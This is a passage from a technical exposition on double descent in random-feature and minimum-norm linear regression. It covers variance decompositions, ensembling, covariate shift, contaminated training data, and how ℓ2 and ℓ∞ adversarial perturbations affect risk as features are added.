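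$$f_j(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{w_j^\top x}{\sqrt D}\right),$$

where the weights w_j are standard normal and φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Ridge regression then fits p coefficients to the n examples. The data are the same whether p is ten or ten million.

The analysis lets n, p and D grow together in fixed proportion. In that limit, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, where the noise stands in for the curved part of φ. The constant

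$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi(z)^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[z\,\varphi(z)])^2},\qquad z \text{ standard normal},$$

compares a feature's total size with that of its linear part. It is 1 for a linear φ and about 1.07 for tanh. The model can learn only linear rules in this limit. If the true rule is itself a wide nonlinear network, its linear part acts as the signal and the rest acts as label noise, so assuming a linear rule costs less generality than it seems to.

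### Splitting the variance without choosing an order

Three things are random in this fit: the first-layer weights, written P for parameters, the sampled inputs X, and the label noise e. To separate their effects, Adlam and Pennington consider how much of the variance of a prediction ŷ one could explain by knowing only some of the sources. If S is the set of known sources, the best guess at ŷ is E[ŷ | S], and the variance of that guess is the explained part. They look for nonnegative parts V_s, one for each nonempty set of sources, that satisfy

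$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid S]\big)=\sum_{s\subseteq S}V_s \qquad\text{for every } S.$$

This subset-sum rule treats all sources alike, and only one set of parts satisfies it. Statisticians know the result as the analysis of variance.

Two sources are enough to see how it works. Let P be the parameters and D the data (in this example, and in the subscripts V_D and V_PD, D stands for the data and not for the number of inputs). Suppose that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and that

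$$\hat y = a + bP + cD + dPD.$$

Averaging ŷ over D leaves a + bP, which has variance b², so V_P = b². Similarly, V_D = c². P and D together account for the full variance, b² + c² + d², so subtracting V_P and V_D leaves the interaction term, V_PD = d². For example, if b and c are zero and d = 3, neither P nor D alone helps predict ŷ, but together they determine whether it is a + 3 or a − 3.

In general, the interaction measures how much the effect of changing the parameters depends on the data. If P′ and D′ are fresh draws, then

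$$V_{PD}=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y(P,D)+\hat y(P',D')-\hat y(P',D)-\hat y(P,D')\big]^2,$$

which also shows that it cannot be negative.

With three sources there are seven parts. Writing v(S) for the explained variance, averaged over test inputs, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
V_P&=v(P),\qquad V_X=v(X),\qquad V_e=v(e),\\
V_{PX}&=v(P,X)-v(P)-v(X),\\
V_{Pe}&=v(P,e)-v(P)-v(e),\\
V_{Xe}&=v(X,e)-v(X)-v(e),\\
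V_{PXe}&=v(P,X,e)-v(P,X)-v(P,e)-v(X,e)+v(P)+v(X)+v(e).
\end{aligned}$$

(In the definitions of V_Pe and V_PXe, the paper prints the pair X, e in one place where it means P, e.)

### Which parts become infinite

Theorem 1 of Adlam and Pennington gives the bias B and all seven parts of the variance in the high-dimensional limit. Two of these parts, V_e and V_Pe, are zero. With tanh, they vanish because reversing the sign of one training input reverses the weight that the fit gives to that example's label, so the label noise cancels when averaged over inputs.

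The rest depend on two numbers. Let F be the n × p table of training features and K = FFᵀ + λnI. Then τ₁ is the limiting average of tr(K⁻¹)/n, and τ₂ that of tr(XXᵀK⁻¹)/(nD). They solve a pair of polynomial equations. With primes for derivatives with respect to λn, the theorem states

$$\begin{aligned}
B&=\frac{\tau_2^2}{\tau_1^2}, & V_P&=\frac{\tau_2'}{\tau_1'}-B,\\
V_X&=\frac{\frac Dn B(\tau_1-\tau_2)^2}{\tau_1^2-\frac Dn(\tau_1-\tau_2)^2}, & V_{PX}&=-\frac{\tau_2'}{\tau_1^2}-B-V_P-V_X,\\
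V_{Xe}&=\sigma^2\,\frac{V_X}{B}, & V_{PXe}&=\sigma^2\Big(-\frac{\tau_1'}{\tau_1^2}-1\Big)-V_{Xe}.
\end{aligned}$$

These expressions become much simpler as the penalty goes to zero. The prediction, averaged over all three sources, is then a fixed share κ of the true value, where

$$\kappa=\tfrac12\Big(m+\rho-\sqrt{(m+\rho)^2-4m}\Big),\qquad m=\frac{\min(n,p)}{D},$$

and the bias is (1 − κ)². Once p exceeds n, m stops changing, so the bias is flat. V_X and V_Xe are flat as well. The remaining parts satisfy

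$$V_P+V_{PX}=(1-\kappa)\,\frac{n}{p-n},\qquad V_{PXe}=\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n}\qquad (p>n).$$

V_P never exceeds 1/4, so the term that grows without limit as p decreases to n is V_PX. More generally, Corollary 1 shows that for fits without a penalty, the bias never increases with width, and only V_PX and V_PXe are infinite at p = n.

The table gives the values for tanh features with D = n/2 and σ² = 0.2. Adlam and Pennington measure error against the noiseless label, so the standard risk is 0.2 higher than the totals.

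| p/n | Bias | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xe | V_PXe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.034 | 0.153 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.182 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.701 | 0.148 | 1.652 | 2.58 |
| 1.1 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.603 | 0.155 | 2.000 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.43 |
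| 4 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| ∞ | 0.004 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.16 |

Unlike the Gaussian model with randomly selected features, this model has a real first descent, with error falling to 0.68 near p = n/2. Models with more than about 1.5n features have lower error than that.

Setting σ² to zero removes the last two parts, but V_PX still diverges. Adlam and Pennington conclude that label noise worsens the peak but does not cause it. This is right, but in the table's setting label noise accounts for about three quarters of the rise near the threshold, and without label noise the height of the peak is proportional to 1 − κ, the share of the true rule that the fit misses on average. The part of the rule that the features cannot capture disturbs the fit much as omitted features did in the Gaussian model.

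It makes sense that the divergent parts are interactions, because the near-zero singular values behind the peak belong to the feature table F, which depends jointly on the weights and the inputs. A set of inputs that produces a very small singular value with one draw of weights usually won't with another, so the small value comes from the combination rather than from either draw alone.

Adlam and Pennington also extend the theorem to the neural tangent kernel, which approximates very wide networks with both layers trained. A network with p hidden units then has p(D + 1) parameters, so p = n is far beyond the interpolation threshold. V_P, V_PX and V_PXe still rise to a second, finite peak just before p = n.

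### Conflicting diagnoses of the same peak

Earlier work had attributed the peak to different sources. Mei and Montanari, who derived the exact risk of random-feature regression in 2019, averaged only over the label noise when defining the bias, so their "bias" equals B + V_P + V_X + V_PX. It rises and falls with model size and becomes infinite at the threshold, which is strange for a quantity meant to measure a model's wrong assumptions.

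Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, included random initialisation as a source of variance and used the law of total variance to split the total in two. They called the part explained by the data "variance due to sampling" and the remainder "variance due to optimization". In the networks measured in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, variance due to sampling rose slowly with width and levelled off, while variance due to optimization fell. Applied to random features, this split puts both divergent interactions into the remainder, so optimisation appears to cause the peak. But one could equally well separate out the part explained by the parameters first, which would put the interactions in the variance due to sampling.

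d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, split the variance into three, removing first the noise, then the initialisation and finally the sampling of inputs. They studied the same kind of model because it approximates networks whose weights barely move during training. Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations with 200 inputs matched it closely. They found that the noise and initialisation variances diverge at p = n, while the bias and the sampling variance only have a kink there and then stay flat. They concluded that noise and initialisation produce the peak.

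Here is how these methods divide the total error of 2.82 at p = 1.1n in the example above.

| Method | Parts | Apparent cause of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | bias 0.66, variance 2.16 | both |
| Neal and colleagues | sampling 0.16, optimisation 2.66 | optimisation |
| The same, starting with the parameters | optimisation 0.05, sampling 2.76 | sampling |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | noise 2.16, initialisation 0.66, sampling 0.003 | noise and initialisation |
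| Adlam and Pennington | V_PX 0.60, V_PXe 2.00, all else 0.21 | interactions |

These calculations are all correct, but they disagree because each ordered split must assign the shared variance to one source, and the sum is then named after that source. In the example with signs, conditioning on the data first leaves b² + d² for the parameters, and conditioning on the parameters first leaves c² + d² for the data. The names matter when choosing a remedy. Adlam and Pennington point out that averaging over initialisations removes the divergence of d'Ascoli and colleagues' "noise variance", and averaging over training sets removes the divergence of their "initialisation variance".

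Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently reached similar conclusions with the same analysis of variance. Their first layer is a random matrix with perpendicular rows, so p cannot exceed D, and their formulas for the separate parts cover only linear networks. At a small penalty of 0.01, the interaction between samples and initialisation is the largest part of the variance. They also show that the results of d'Ascoli and colleagues' scheme depend on the order in which the sources are removed. After label noise, whichever is removed next, the samples or the initialisation, is the dominant source over a wide range of D/n.

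In Lin and Dobriban's model, the best penalty is the same as for randomly selected features. With this penalty, the two divergent interactions become small, while the other parts stay at about the same scale. The risk then falls steadily with p, as it did for linear regression. Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the interactions are so large. They suggest that these parts are the most sensitive to too little regularisation, but call this explanation somewhat circular.

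### Averaging over initialisations or over datasets

The symmetric parts also predict what happens if one averages several fitted models. Suppose we draw k_P sets of first-layer weights and k_D independent training sets, fit a model to every combination, and average all k_P·k_D predictions. The bias does not change. Each part of the variance shrinks according to the sources in its subscript:

$$\frac{V_P}{k_P},\qquad \frac{V_X+V_e+V_{Xe}}{k_D},\qquad \frac{V_{PX}+V_{Pe}+V_{PXe}}{k_Pk_D}.$$

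An ensemble averages over initialisations, and bagging averages over training sets. Either can flatten the peak, because both k_P and k_D divide the divergent interactions. In the example at p = 1.1n, four initialisations reduce the error from 2.82 to 0.83, and four training sets reduce it to 0.75. Exactly at p = n and without a penalty, any finite number of models still has infinite error. (Averaging cannot raise the adversarial risk above the mean of the members' risks either, because the worst-case squared error is convex in the prediction function.)

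Adlam and Pennington checked this by simulation. They used 8,192 inputs, 16,384 training examples, tanh features, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and a penalty of only 10⁻⁶ on the diagonal of K. The peak shrank as either k_P or k_D increased, in line with the predicted curves.

If computing power limits the total number of fits k_P·k_D, the interactions are the same however one divides it, and only the other parts matter. Minimising their sum gives the best ratio

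$$\frac{k_D}{k_P}=\frac{V_X+V_e+V_{Xe}}{V_P}.$$

In the example, this ratio is about 0.2 at p = n/4, 7 at p = 2n and 16 at p = 4n. Small models gain more from new initialisations than from new data. The reverse is true of large models because they already have enough random features to average out.

The comparison accounts for the number of fits but not the amount of data they use. Ordinary bagging resamples a single training set, so its samples are not independent, and an analyst who had two independent training sets could pool them. Without a penalty, however, pooling can increase the error. At p = 2n, averaging the fits from two sets of n examples reduces the error from 0.43 to 0.23, whereas a single fit to all 2n examples would be exactly at the interpolation threshold.

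Averaging over infinitely many initialisations, with the training data fixed, leaves only the bias, V_X and V_Xe. Past the threshold these do not depend on width, so the ensemble's error is constant for all p > n, as d'Ascoli and colleagues also found. In the example it is 0.16, the same as for one infinitely wide model. Extra width past the threshold therefore helps only by reducing the variance from the random first layer.

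### Test inputs from a different distribution

Inputs can change even without an attacker. Under covariate shift, test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs, but the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, worked out the random-feature model's error when training and test inputs are normally distributed with different covariance matrices.

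A shift does more damage if it puts weight on directions in which the training data varied little. For each principal direction of the training inputs, let s be the training variance and r the test variance. Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another if its total test variance is at least as large and the ratio of its r to the other shift's r never increases as s increases. Many pairs of shifts can't be ordered this way, and which one does more harm can then depend on the model.

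Suppose that a third of the directions have training variance 2 and the rest have 1/2, and that at test time all have variance 1. The average variance is the same, but the shift is hard. For ordinary least squares on all D inputs with n > D + 1, the error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{D}{n-D-1}\times\text{average of }\frac rs,$$

and the average is 1.5 instead of 1, so the shift raises the error by half. An easy shift, which emphasises the well-explored directions further, lowers it.

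For random features, a harder shift that keeps the overall scale always raises the bias. It is guaranteed to raise the total error only if the label noise σ² is below about 0.07 for tanh, or 0.36 for the ReLU function max(0, z), when inputs have an average variance of one. With more noise, the variance can fall as the bias rises.

Extra width reduces the damage. Without a penalty and past the threshold, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the error on shifted inputs falls with p, and that the gap between a harder and an easier shift also narrows. Their formulas show why. For equal overall scales, width enters both errors only through n/(p − n), as it did without any shift:

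$$\text{error} = \text{constant} + C\,\frac{n}{p-n}.$$

The constant and C depend on the test distribution, and C is larger for a harder shift. As the width p grows, the gap shrinks toward the difference between the two constants, not toward zero.

The same formula implies that plotting the error on shifted inputs against the error on unshifted inputs for models of different widths gives a straight line. Its slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. In the example with training variances 2 and 1/2, ReLU features and D = n/2, the slope is about 1.14. However, the theoretical relation is far from linear when p < n. Similar lines had already appeared in experiments. Recht and colleagues had found that a gain of 1.0 percentage point on the standard test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected set.

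Regularisation is harder to tune when the inputs shift. If the penalty is optimal for the shifted inputs, the numerical curves fall steadily with p. An analyst with only training data would tune it for unshifted inputs, and for hard shifts the curves then still have a hump, away from p = n. For very wide models, this problem disappears for shifts that preserve the overall scale, because the same penalty is optimal for all of them.

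These results on covariate shift do not carry over to adversarial attacks. The shift is chosen before the model is fitted and spreads its effect over many directions, regardless of what the model learned. An attacker sees the fitted coefficients and moves each input in the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive. The true label also changes with the input under covariate shift, while adversarial risk holds it fixed.

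### Contaminated training data

The simulations in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, from May 2026, corrupt the training set and keep the test set clean. They use ordinary linear regression with 50 training examples, 5 to 5,000 features and 20 nonzero true coefficients. Label contamination raises between 10% and 50% of the training labels by 100. Input contamination affects the same proportions of examples, raising a tenth of the coordinates in each by 100. Every result is an average over 500 repetitions.

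With contaminated labels, the test error of the minimum-norm fit has no first descent. It rises until p = n, then falls all the way to p = 5,000, where it is comparable to the error after clean training. The study concludes that when p is large, the minimum-norm fit does better than all the outlier-resistant methods it tested, including regression with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors linearly instead of quadratically. With 200 training examples, the error still fell once p exceeded n when 90% of the labels were contaminated.

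This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. With independent, centred features, the Gaussian formula from the weak-feature models applies, and the contamination acts as extra label noise. For 12 contaminated labels out of 50, the formula gives an error of about 290 at p = 5. At p = 5,000, the contamination adds only about 24, because the fit spreads it over thousands of irrelevant features. But the fit spreads the signal just as thinly and misses 99% of it, so the second descent here is mostly a return toward predicting zero. With standard normal true coefficients and ignoring ordinary noise, the total error at p = 5,000 is about 44, compared with about 20 for always predicting zero.

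Contaminated inputs hardly changed the curves for the minimum-norm fit, probably because a corrupted example has a feature vector about thirty times longer than a clean one. Very small coefficients are then enough to fit its label, so the example has little influence on the rest of the fit.

The benefit of many features also depends on the mean of the inputs. When every feature had mean 5 instead of 0, the error after label contamination did not fall below its level at small p, even with thousands of features. The contamination always adds a positive amount, and inputs with a common mean all point partly in the same direction. The fit can learn the average contamination along that direction and then add it to the prediction for every test input.

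## The minimum-norm fit when its inputs are attacked

An attacker who knows the fitted coefficients can do more harm than a shift of the inputs chosen in advance. In linear regression, the extra harm depends only on the sizes of the original errors and the coefficients, so results on double descent already provide most of what is needed to calculate it.

### How much an attack adds to the error

Let e = y − xᵀβ̂ be the error on an unaltered input. Changing the input by Δ moves the prediction by Δᵀβ̂, so the new error is e − Δᵀβ̂. The best attack moves the prediction as far as possible in the direction that increases the error's magnitude.

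For an ℓ2 attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the movement to ε‖β̂‖, and a change of length ε parallel to β̂ reaches that limit. For an ℓ∞ attack, no coordinate can change by more than ε, so the movement is at most ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖β̂‖₁. The attacker reaches this limit by changing every coordinate by the full ε, with signs that match those of the coefficients. (Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on neural networks does the same to a local linear approximation of the network.) The worst squared error is therefore

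$$\max_{\Delta}\big(y-(x+\Delta)^\top\hat\beta\big)^2=\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where ‖β̂‖_* is the Euclidean norm for ℓ2 attacks and ‖β̂‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks. Ribeiro and Schön prove this identity for a whole family of attacks. The best change is the same for every input except for its sign, so an attacker can work it out once and reuse it.

Averaging over examples gives

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}=R+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\beta\|_*^2+2\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}|e|.$$

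The mean absolute error E|e| lies between 0 and √R, which leads to the bounds

$$R+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\beta\|_*^2\;\le\;R^{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;\big(\sqrt R+\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|_*\big)^2\;\le\;2\big(R+\varepsilon^2\|\hat\beta\|_*^2\big).$$

The standard risk and ε‖β̂‖_* thus determine the adversarial risk to within a factor of two. Even when the standard risk is tiny, the adversarial risk can grow without limit, but only if ε‖β̂‖_* does too.

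If the inputs and the noise are normal, e is normal too, and its mean absolute value is exactly √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times √R. Writing N for ‖β̂‖², the ℓ2 adversarial risk becomes

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}=R+\varepsilon^2N+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{RN}.$$

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) proves this for independent standard normal features. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) states it for normal inputs with any covariance and for any attack norm, so replacing √N with ‖β̂‖₁ gives the ℓ∞ version. For small attacks, the last term matters more than the middle one because it is proportional to ε rather than ε².

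Nonlinear models have no such identity. Ribeiro and Schön note that if a function's output changes by at most L per unit of input change, then L can replace the norm, but only in the upper bound. This is because the function may be steepest far from any real input.

### Risk and norm for independent features

The effect of adding features on adversarial risk now comes down to how R and N change. Hastie and colleagues give both for independent features with mean zero and variance one, as n and p grow at a fixed ratio γ = p/n. In their simplest model there are no omitted features, and the true coefficients have the same total length ‖β‖ for every p. With σ² included in the risk, the limits are

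$$R\to\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma}&\gamma<1,\\[2mm]\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}&\gamma>1,\end{cases}
\qquad
N\to\begin{cases}\|\beta\|^2+\dfrac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}&\gamma<1,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\|\beta\|^2}{\gamma}+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}&\gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

R and N both peak at the threshold because the small singular values there amplify the label noise in the fitted coefficients. This noise adds error to the coefficients, which raises R, and lengthens the coefficient vector, which raises N by the same amount.

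Past the threshold, N falls because the noise part shrinks and because the fit captures only a share 1/γ of the squared signal. The signal that disappears from N reappears in R as bias. Each unit of squared signal that the fit misses therefore adds 1 to the standard risk and takes ε² off the attack term. Adding the two gives

$$R+\varepsilon^2N=\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{\gamma}\Big)+\frac{(1+\varepsilon^2)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\qquad(\gamma>1).$$

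When ε is at least 1, this sum falls as features are added, even where the standard risk is rising.

Ribeiro and Schön illustrate this with ‖β‖² = 2, σ² = 1 and 300 training examples. The standard risk has a local minimum at γ = ‖β‖/(‖β‖ − σ) ≈ 3.4. (They print a plus sign in the denominator, which would put the minimum below the threshold.) Between γ = 3.4 and γ = 10, the standard risk rises from 2.83 to 2.91, but N falls from 1.00 to 0.31. For normal inputs and ε = 2, the adversarial risk falls from 12.2 to 7.2 over the same range. Their simulations agree closely with the bounds.

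They also observe that the adversarial risk past the threshold can be lower than anywhere below it. That is true here. With γ close to zero, the fit recovers the true coefficients almost exactly, and its adversarial risk is about 13.5. But always predicting zero has a risk of 3 under any attack, because changing the inputs doesn't change the prediction. As with the contaminated labels, most of the second descent here comes from the fit moving back toward predicting zero.

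In this example, no fit past the threshold does better under attack than always predicting zero, even at ε = 0.1. When γ is large, the fit's advantage in standard risk shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, but the risk added by the attack shrinks only in proportion to ε/√γ. For any fixed ε, the added risk therefore exceeds the advantage once there are enough features.

Correlation between features can lower the standard risk while making the fit more vulnerable to attack. In an appendix, Ribeiro and Schön consider random true coefficients and features with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The inputs then vary less in most directions, which multiplies the missed signal in R by 1 − ρ. The smaller variation makes the coefficients harder to estimate, which divides the noise term in N by 1 − ρ. With ‖β‖² = 4, σ² = 1 and p = 2n, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the standard risk from 4 to 3 but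 raises N from 3 to 4. The correlated fit is therefore better without an attack, equally good at ε = 1 and worse under stronger attacks.

### Forty examples and a hundred features, under attack

The example from Belkin and colleagues has D = 100, n = 40, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/25. As before, τ² is the combined variance of the noise and the omitted features. The fitted vector is the sum of the projected signal, Πβ_T, and the noise part, X_T⁺η. Their product averages to zero, so for p > n + 1 the expected squared norm is

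$$N=\|\beta_T\|^2\,\frac np+\tau^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}.$$

For p ≤ n − 2, it is ‖β_T‖² + τ²p/(n − p − 1).

If the analyst picks features at random, they carry a fraction p/D of the signal on average, so the first term equals n/D = 0.4 for every p above the threshold. Substituting the numbers gives N = 25.2/(p − 41), and the standard risk is N + 0.24. Each added feature therefore lowers both, and the second descent still occurs under an ℓ2 attack of any strength.

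| Features fitted, p | Standard risk, R | Squared norm, N | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.08 | 1.95 | 4.99 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 91.0 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.81 | 5.19 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.95 |

The last two columns come from substituting the expected values of R and N into the Gaussian formula. This approximation can only overstate the average adversarial risk, because the average of √(RN) over training sets is at most the square root of the product of the averages of R and N. It is least accurate near the threshold, where rare and very bad fits dominate the averages.

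At ε = 0.1, the full model has lower adversarial risk than any smaller model. At ε = 1, it is still the best model past the interpolation threshold, but models with one to four features do better, and predicting zero does better still. The full model beats predicting zero only up to about ε = 0.37, which is less than 4% of the typical input length of 10.

Some of this weakness would remain with any linear predictor. Javanmard and colleagues show that with independent standard normal features, the linear predictor with the lowest ℓ2 adversarial risk is the true coefficient vector multiplied by a number below one. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) contains the same result. In the example, the best linear predictor has an adversarial risk of about 0.08 at ε = 0.1 and 0.96 at ε = 1. Above ε ≈ 1.23, no linear predictor does better than predicting zero.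 The full model's risk of 0.76 at ε = 0.1 is therefore mostly due to having too little data, while at ε = 1 even knowing β exactly would hardly help.

Dohmatob and Scetbon show that, for ℓ2 attacks, shrinking the true coefficients as ridge would with a penalty of ε² brings the adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best possible. With independent features, this means dividing β by 1 + ε². At ε = 1 in the example, the resulting adversarial risk is 0.97, almost the same as the optimum.

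The minimum-norm fit also shrinks the coefficients, but the amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on ε. On average, it multiplies the true coefficients by n/p, which is 0.4 for the full model. It also adds random error in other directions, and an attacker can exploit the resulting coefficients just as well as the correct ones.

Adding features in order of importance changes the risk curve. With β_j² proportional to 1/j², the standard risk rises from 0.44 at p = 53 to 0.67 at p = 100, while N falls from 0.90 to 0.43. Over the same range, the adversarial risk falls from about 2.35 to 1.95 at ε = 1 but rises from 0.55 to 0.76 at ε = 0.1. The best small model, with 14 features, has an adversarial risk of 0.18 at ε = 0.1 and 1.68 at ε = 1. It does better than predicting zero up to about ε = 0.72, nearly twice the limit for the full model. The full model does better than the small one only above ε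 ≈ 1.27, where predicting zero is better than either.

More training data can also make the minimum-norm fit more vulnerable, because the fit then captures more of the signal, which lengthens its coefficient vector. With all 100 features, as n rises from 10 to 20 to 40, the standard risk falls from 0.94 to 0.85 to 0.67, while the adversarial risk at ε = 1 rises from about 1.55 to 1.73 to 1.95.

### Weak features and attacks on every coordinate

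ℓ∞ attacks depend on ‖β̂‖₁, which can be anything from ‖β̂‖ to √p‖β̂‖. It is largest when all coefficients have the same size, which is typical of weak features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a conflict between standard accuracy and robustness can arise in a simple classification problem. Ribeiro and Schön adapt the construction to regression.

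The label y is standard normal. Given y, each of p features is independently normal with mean y/√p and variance 1/p. (The paper prints a scaling that does not match its own results, and these are the values that do.) The best prediction from one feature alone has a squared error of 0.5, since the feature's noise is as large as its signal. Giving every feature the coefficient 1/√p averages the noise away, and the prediction equals y plus an error of variance 1/p. The standard risk is therefore 1/p. (The exact optimum shrinks the coefficients by a further factor of p/(p + 1), which makes little difference.)

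The coefficient vector has Euclidean length 1 for every p, but the sum of its entries is √p. With ε = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives the following risks.

| Features, p | Standard risk | ℓ2 adversarial risk | ℓ∞ adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100 |

Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1. With 100 features, the model is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs, still very good under the ℓ2 attack, and worse than predicting zero under the ℓ∞ attack. As the number of features p increases, the risks on unaltered inputs and under the ℓ2 attack fall, while the risk under the ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to p. Ribeiro and Schön find the same pattern when the coefficients come from a minimum-norm fit to training data.

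The attack succeeds because it changes the input just as a real change in the label would. Each feature has mean y/√p, so with 100 features, adding 0.1 to each one produces exactly the input that the same noise would have given with a label one unit higher. No predictor can distinguish the two cases, but adversarial risk is still computed with the original label, so any model that uses these features well must have high adversarial risk.

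### The ℓ1 norm of a minimum-norm fit

In the weak-feature example the good coefficients are known, but a fit has to estimate them. Past the threshold, the fit's Euclidean norm shrinks as features are added, which might offset the growing number of coordinates. For independent features and 100 training examples, Ribeiro and Schön found that the ℓ1 norm stayed close to its upper limit, √p times the Euclidean norm.

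To explain this, they studied the part of the fit that comes from the signal, which is the projection of β onto a random n-dimensional subspace. From simulations, they conjectured that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Pi\beta\|_1=c\sqrt n\,\|\beta\|,\qquad c\approx0.8.$$

If so, the ℓ1 norm does not fall as p grows. The Euclidean norm of the projection shrinks as √(n/p), but the extra coordinates offset this decrease.

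The conjecture cannot hold exactly with a single constant, because when p = n the projection leaves β unchanged, and vectors of equal length can have very different ℓ1 norms. For large n and p = 2n, c is about 0.56 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 0.82 if all coefficients are equal, but both values approach √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 as p/n grows. The projection equals (n/p)β plus a remainder that points in a nearly random direction. When p is much larger than n, the remainder dominates, and a random vector with p coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80√p times its length.

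Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, support this picture with a theorem about the whole fit, including the effect of label noise. For independent standard normal features, their result implies that β̂ behaves like (n/p)β plus independent normal noise in every coordinate. The match holds for any summary of β̂ that changes little when β̂ does, and ‖β̂‖₁/√p is one. The theorem requires some label noise and a ratio p/n that stays bounded and above 1. When p/n is large, it gives

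$$\|\hat\beta\|_1\approx\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sqrt{n\,(\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2)},$$

which does not depend on p.

In the case with forty examples and a hundred features, the full model has ‖β̂‖₁ of about 5.3 if all true coefficients are equal. An ℓ∞ attack then makes the model worse than predicting zero once ε exceeds about 0.05, which is a twentieth of a standard deviation in each feature.

### What a fixed ε means as features are added

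An attack radius is meaningful only relative to the units of the inputs. If an analyst divides every feature by η, the fitted coefficients become η times as large and the predictions stay the same. But an attack of radius ε on the rescaled inputs does as much damage as one of radius ηε on the original inputs.

This matters because the units often depend on p in studies of high-dimensional regression. Independent features with variance one form an input of Euclidean length about √p, so dividing by √p keeps the length roughly constant as features are added. The largest coordinate grows much more slowly, like √log p for normal features, so dividing by √log p keeps it roughly constant. Ribeiro and Schön consider both scalings. The table shows how the attack term of a minimum-norm fit to independent features changes with p when n and ε stay fixed.

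| Units of the features | Attack term for ℓ2, ε‖β̂‖ | Attack term for ℓ∞, ε‖β̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| variance one | falls as 1/√p | levels off |
| divided by √log p | falls as √(log p / p) | grows as √log p |
| divided by √p | levels off | grows as √p |

With n = 100, p = 1,000, ‖β‖² = σ² = 1 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the same fit has an adversarial risk of about 6 in the first units, 18 in the second and 1,400 in the third. Predicting zero has an adversarial risk of 2 in all three.

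When features are divided by √p, a fixed ℓ∞ attack grows relative to the inputs as p increases. At p = 10,000, each feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, and ε = 0.1 is ten times that. Dohmatob and Scetbon call an attack "genuinely small" only if ε is much smaller than the average size of an input, measured in the same norm as the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, a fixed ε meets this condition before the features are divided by √p, but not afterwards when p is large.

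The weak-feature example has the same mismatch, since its inputs keep a constant Euclidean length while the attacker may change each coordinate by a constant amount. Ribeiro and Schön point out that the arguments of Tsipras and colleagues and of Goodfellow and colleagues have it too, and that it often goes unnoticed. The mismatch does not make the examples wrong, since the right units depend on what an attacker can do. A photograph's pixels keep the same range of brightness at any resolution, so a fixed change per pixel is a reasonable limit for images. But in the weak-feature example, each feature becomes fainter as more are added, so an attacker who can still change each one by 0.1 becomes more powerful.

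### Better predictions and weaker robustness in one model

With independent features and no omitted ones, a small model usually has a lower standard risk than any model past the threshold. An analyst would have little reason to use a large model, so its weakness under attack would not matter much. Ribeiro and Schön therefore turn to the latent-space model from Hastie and colleagues, where extra features average out measurement noise and the larger model has the lower standard risk.

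A vector z of d hidden variables, independent and standard normal, determines both the label and the features:

$$y=\theta^\top z+\xi,\qquad x=Wz+u.$$

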